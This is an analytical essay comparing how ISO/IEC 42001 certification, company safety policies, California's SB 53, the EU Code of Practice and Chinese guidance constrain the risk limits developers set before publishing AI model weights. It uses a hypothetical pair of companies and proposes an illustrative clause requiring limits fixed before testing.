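A test result affects a release only if someone compares it with a limit. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer sets that limit, makes the comparison, and designates the managers who accept the remaining risk. This may be enough if developers choose sensible limits. Otherwise, someone outside the company needs to set the limit or have the power to overrule the developer.

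### Two companies with the same model

Suppose two companies, Ash and Birch, train a coding model together and each keeps a copy of the weights. They share test results showing that the model completes 50 of 100 hard hacking tasks after malicious fine-tuning. Before the tests, each company wrote down the highest score at which it would publish the weights. Ash chose 30 and Birch chose 70, so Ash offers the model only as a hosted service, while Birch publishes the weights.

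Ash and Birch can both conform to ISO/IEC 42001. Each company has criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk (6.1.1), and each has assessed what foreseeable misuse could do to people and societies (6.1.4) and compared the risk with its criteria (6.1.2). Ash's management approved a plan to keep the weights private, while Birch's management approved publication and accepted the residual risk (6.1.3). An auditor could certify both companies if their records are in order.

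The text supports Birch's freedom to choose how much risk to accept. Annex B of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition recommends that an AI policy reflect the "amount of risk the organization is willing to pursue or retain". Clause 4.2 requires a company to identify its interested parties' requirements, but lets it decide which of them its management system will address. A hospital worried about ransomware is plausibly an interested party. Birch could record the hospital's concern and decide not to address it through its management system, but it would still have to consider the harm in its impact assessment.

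Birch isn't necessarily careless. It may believe that defenders will gain more from the weights than attackers will, or that a rival will soon publish something similar. But anyone can now download a model equivalent to the one Ash thought too dangerous to publish, so Ash has given up the benefits of publishing while protecting almost nobody. When several companies hold equivalent models, the company with the loosest release criteria determines the risk for everyone.

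### What an auditor can object to

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) reproduces the rules that certifiers follow under ISO/IEC 42006. Auditors judge a client against ISO/IEC 42001 and the client's own documented processes. For any nonconformity, they must cite a specific requirement and the evidence that the client failed to meet it. An auditor who considers Birch's limit of 70 reckless has no requirement to cite, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit.

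The auditor would have more to work with if Birch had behaved differently.

| What Birch did | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|
| Set its limit at 100 out of 100 | Object that this limit rules nothing out, so it doesn't separate acceptable from unacceptable risk (6.1.1) |
| Published without management's acceptance of the residual risk | Object under 6.1.3 if no acceptance, even a general one, covers the model |
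| Published a model that scored 75, against its own limit of 70 | Object if Birch's procedures make the limit binding, because auditors check that clients follow their own policies |
| Raised its limit from 40 to 70 after seeing the score | Ask who approved the change and whether assessments are still comparable (6.1.2), though no clause forbids the change |
| Left weight releases out of the certificate's scope | Object if they are a significant process or risk for the AI system, because certifiers have to make sure the scope includes these |
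| Set its limit at 70 beforehand and kept to it | Find no requirement that the limit breaches |

The rule on scope makes it harder for a developer to certify its chatbot without including the weights behind it. Auditors must also confirm that the client has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for. They could ask Birch what it does before an upload, and Birch could answer that it compares the test score with its limit.

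An auditor can't tell Birch to adopt Ash's limit either, because certifiers may not recommend specific solutions. If the evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk, the lead auditor has to report it to Birch and, if possible, to the certification body. They may then change the audit plan or end the audit, but neither step prevents the upload. Confidentiality rules also stop the certifier from warning outsiders without Birch's written consent, unless the law requires disclosure.

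Timing also weakens the certifier's position, because Birch could publish a model months before an auditor sees the file. Surveillance audits take place at least once a calendar year, except in recertification years. If the certifier finds a serious failure, it can suspend or withdraw the certificate, which could hurt a company whose customers insist on certification.

Auditors may lack the expertise to set limits. ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and only one year of experience with AI. Someone with that background can check that Birch ran its tests and followed its procedure, but judging whether a biology score is dangerous takes other expertise. Technical experts can advise an audit team, though they would still need an agreed limit to apply.

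One option is to certify the model as a product. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) notes that certifying a management system can form part of a product certification scheme. Such a scheme could set a maximum score, which the auditor could cite against Birch. An ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must state that it doesn't authorise product labelling, so Birch can't present its weights as certified.

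### Limits that companies publish

Some developers publish policies that specify which capabilities would require stronger safeguards or a halt. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve of these policies. Nine, all but those of Magic, Cohere and Nvidia, set conditions for halting deployment. Seven committed the developer to testing in a way that doesn't underestimate a model's full capabilities.

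The policies set different limits even for similar risks. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compared a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. Meta's thresholds depended on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If several downloadable models can already help a novice with part of an attack, a new model offering the same help might still exceed OpenAI's threshold, because the 2021 baseline is fixed. Meta could argue under its wording that the new model enables nothing unique. OpenAI's fixed baseline therefore avoids the problem with DeepSeek's tiers, in which a rival's release can reduce the scrutiny a model receives.

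If Ash and Birch published their policies, customers and researchers could see that one limit was more than twice the other, which the two certificates don't show. They could then press Birch to explain its choice. But a voluntary policy wouldn't let them stop the release, and Birch could revise the policy.

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, makes a published policy legally binding on the largest developers. According to the text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model.

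The act has no general exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. This avoids the dispute over whether publication is "deployment" under ISO/IEC 42001. However, the framework duty applies only to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It therefore doesn't cover a smaller developer that publishes a dangerous model.

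If Ash and Birch were both large enough for SB 53's requirements to apply, both could comply and still keep their different limits. Birch would have to publish its approach and follow it, and the state could seek a penalty if it didn't. SB 53 makes it harder for Birch to ignore its own limit, but doesn't let California lower that limit from 70 to 30.

### The EU's duty to decide before proceeding

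The EU goes further by requiring a company to justify its limit to a regulator. The AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced models on the EU market. In the *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code of Practice's safety and security chapter describe it as a voluntary way to meet those duties. Companies that don't sign the code still have the legal duties but may show compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

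The safety chapter in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial edition of the full text, applies only to models with systemic risk, whether they are open or closed. The code exempts some open-source models from certain documentation measures, but not those with systemic risk.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the decision in four main steps:

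1. The company defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. At least one tier has to be above the model's current level. The company explains why its tiers keep the risk acceptable (Measure 4.1).
2. It assesses the model against the tiers with a safety margin. The margin has to take account of tests that underestimate the model, later gains in capability, and safeguards that people get around or switch off (4.1).
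3. It proceeds only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to take measures such as adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market, and then repeat the assessment (4.2).
4. It gives the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, describes the safety margin and explains how the company decided (7.2).

Step 3 is the main difference from ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no limit on the risk that management may accept. Measure 4.2 forbids the company to proceed unless it has determined that the risk is acceptable.

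Several of the Code's measures suit open weights well. Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company plans to distribute the model (5.1). One example of a safeguard is keeping the weights private at first. The company must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable (4.2). The Code lists withdrawal and recall among the possible responses, but these work only for a hosted model, so a developer of open weights has to consider foreseeable risks when it first decides whether to release them.

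The Code also asks for more separation inside the company than DeepSeek has, since DeepSeek's committee includes members of its product team. A signatory can partly satisfy the measure on responsibilities by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who isn't also responsible for research or product development (8.1).

### Where the EU duty is weaker

The company must approve its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market (1.1). It therefore has to set the limit before publication, but it may do so after the tests. Birch could test its model, get a score of 50, adopt a limit of 70, and launch two weeks later. If Birch already had a framework, it would have to record the change and its reasons (1.3), so the AI Office could see what had happened.

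Birch may want to publish the weights of a model it has already hosted for a year. The full assessment is due before a model goes on the market, so Birch would have done it before the hosted launch. Publishing the weights changes who can use and modify the model, which probably undermines the original justification and so requires an updated report and a new assessment (7.6). But the explicit duty to finish both before going ahead covers a "deliberate change to a model", and Birch could argue that it had changed only the access. This argument is weak, because Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. Adding a sentence that applies the duty to weight releases would remove the doubt.

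A release also doesn't need the AI Office's approval. The Office receives the report by the time the company places the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim report (7.7). Officials may therefore read Birch's full justification after thousands of people have downloaded the weights. The Commission's enforcement powers, including recalls, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A fine or an order could influence Birch's next release, but a recall could remove only official copies of the weights.

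Still, the duty would require Birch to explain to officials why 70 is acceptable and how much of that figure is safety margin, and they could reject the explanation. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be of limited help to Birch, because signatories may be able to rely on international standards only where those standards cover the Code's provisions, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of Measure 4.2.

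### China's unsettled limit

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, not a law, and doesn't require developers to get a licence before uploading weights. Version 2.0, published in September 2025 under the direction of the country's internet regulator, classifies AI risks and recommends countermeasures. It is separate from the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a stricter, three-level proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented at a court roundtable in May 2026. Developers of basic models would file with a regulator. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Core technology affecting national security would in principle stay closed. As of August, the proposal had not become law, though the commerce ministry had met Alibaba,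 ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government can already stop a particular release by legal or other means, so it may not need a new law. He infers that officials didn't regard the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as unacceptable, since all three were released. That is plausible, but officials may have allowed the releases without assessing the risk, and they have published no decision that outsiders could examine.

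A Chinese version of Birch could therefore be refused permission to release without knowing the limit in advance. SB 53 has almost the opposite weakness, because it requires a developer to state its thresholds but gives no official the job of approving the release.

### The sources of compulsion compared

| Source | Takes effect before publication | Covers modified weights | Limit fixed in advance | Refusal possible |
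|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own criteria under ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if the company ties them to release | Only if the company chooses to test them | Yes, but the company can revise them | Yes, by management |
| Certifier under ISO/IEC 42006 | No, audits follow a separate schedule | Checks only what the company's system requires | Sets no limit | Can refuse a certificate, not a release |
| Published company policies, December 2025 | 9 of 12 specify when evaluations take place | 7 of 12 aim to measure full capability | 9 of 12 have capability thresholds | 9 of 12 have conditions for halting deployment |
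| California's SB 53 | Yes, the framework covers deployment decisions | Not explicitly | Company's own published thresholds | If the company's framework provides for it |
| EU Code | Yes, but less clear for a hosted model published later | Yes, through safeguards and the safety margin | Company's own tiers, at least two weeks before launch | Yes, the company must not proceed if risk is unacceptable |
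| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance only | No binding test | No binding limit | No power of its own, though officials can intervene |

The EU Code comes closest to passing all four tests. But the company still proposes the risk limit and decides whether to release the model, and the regulator can mostly just challenge that decision after the release.

### The case for leaving limits to companies

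A limit set by law or by company policy can become too strict as other models improve. A company can replace its own limit in weeks, and the EU Code allows for this by requiring companies to review their frameworks at least every twelve months. A legislature would struggle to review a number written into a statute that often.

Companies also know more about their own models and intended users than outsiders do. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to hospitals and banks as well as AI developers, and no single error rate or capability score would suit all of them. Even leading AI developers such as OpenAI and Meta set different thresholds, so a regulator would have no agreed figure to copy.

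An outside limit can also be far too broad. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by the Chinese scholar Huang Li to bar the release of any model whose published weights could be used to find system vulnerabilities. Read literally, the proposal would cover many ordinary coding models, including ones that defenders use to repair software. Webster adds that the danger depends on an attacker's skill, resources and motives as well as on the model. A limit based only on a capability score would leave out those factors. A mistaken outside limit would also affect every developer at once.

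### The case for outside limits

Birch gains customers and attention by publishing its model, but hospitals and others outside the company would suffer most of the damage if criminals used it. Birch therefore has a reason to accept more risk than they would. A careful process can make Birch record the harm to them, but it doesn't give them a say in how much risk is acceptable.

Competition makes this worse. Ash may regret its caution if it sees Birch's model spread, and choose a higher risk limit next time. If both had to follow the same limit, Ash wouldn't lose users to Birch by being careful.

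A dangerous model can be released even if every developer means well. Suppose ten developers hold similar models that are too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own acceptable. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice they may share tests and make the same mistakes, which would lower the figure. But once one developer publishes, the others can't undo the release by withholding their own models.

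The last point is the strongest reason to treat weights differently from a hosted service. If a limit proves too strict, a regulator can relax it and the developer can publish later. The delay hurts defenders and researchers, who go without the model until then. If the limit is too loose, tightening it affects only future releases.

Companies are well placed to choose and update tests, but they have no special claim to decide how much danger other people should bear. An outside body could define the unacceptable outcome, such as a model giving a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, and let companies propose tests and score limits that would keep a model well short of it. The body would need enough expertise to reject a weak proposal, and would have to do so before the company uploads the weights.

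### A clause that would pass all four tests

The following sentence is an illustration and doesn't come from any standard or law:

> No one in the organisation shall publish a model's weights until a named person with authority to refuse the release has recorded that the model stayed within a risk limit written before testing, even after experts fine-tuned it for harmful use.

The clause applies before publication and covers modified weights. It requires the risk limit to be set in advance and the weights to stay private if the model exceeds that limit. It would have to be one of the main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, because a developer can exclude a control in Annex A. An auditor could check compliance by comparing the dates of the limit, the tests, the decision and the upload.

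Birch could still publish under this clause because it wrote its limit of 70 before testing and the model scored 50. The four tests establish whether a company made a real decision about risk, not whether it chose a defensible limit. To constrain Birch, the clause would have to require "a risk limit approved by an independent body and written before testing".

The main direct cost would be expert fine-tuning. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with millions of dollars, a budget that a university or start-up couldn't match. The testers would also create a dangerous version of the model and have to keep it from leaking. If a test proved faulty, the developer would have to write a new limit and test again, even if everyone agreed that the model was harmless.

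Applying the clause to every upload would require an impractical amount of testing. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to Cheung and Wang. Testing each for half a day would take one person at least 50,000 working days, or roughly 227 years at 220 days a year. The clause would therefore need an exemption for models that are clearly far from any dangerous capability. A brief screening test could decide most cases, but developers would have a reason to design it so that their models passed.

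Independent approval would add the cost of an expert body and delay each new limit. It would also make certification less attractive to the companies it was meant to restrain. Birch could give up its certificate and publish anyway, unless a law or its customers required one.
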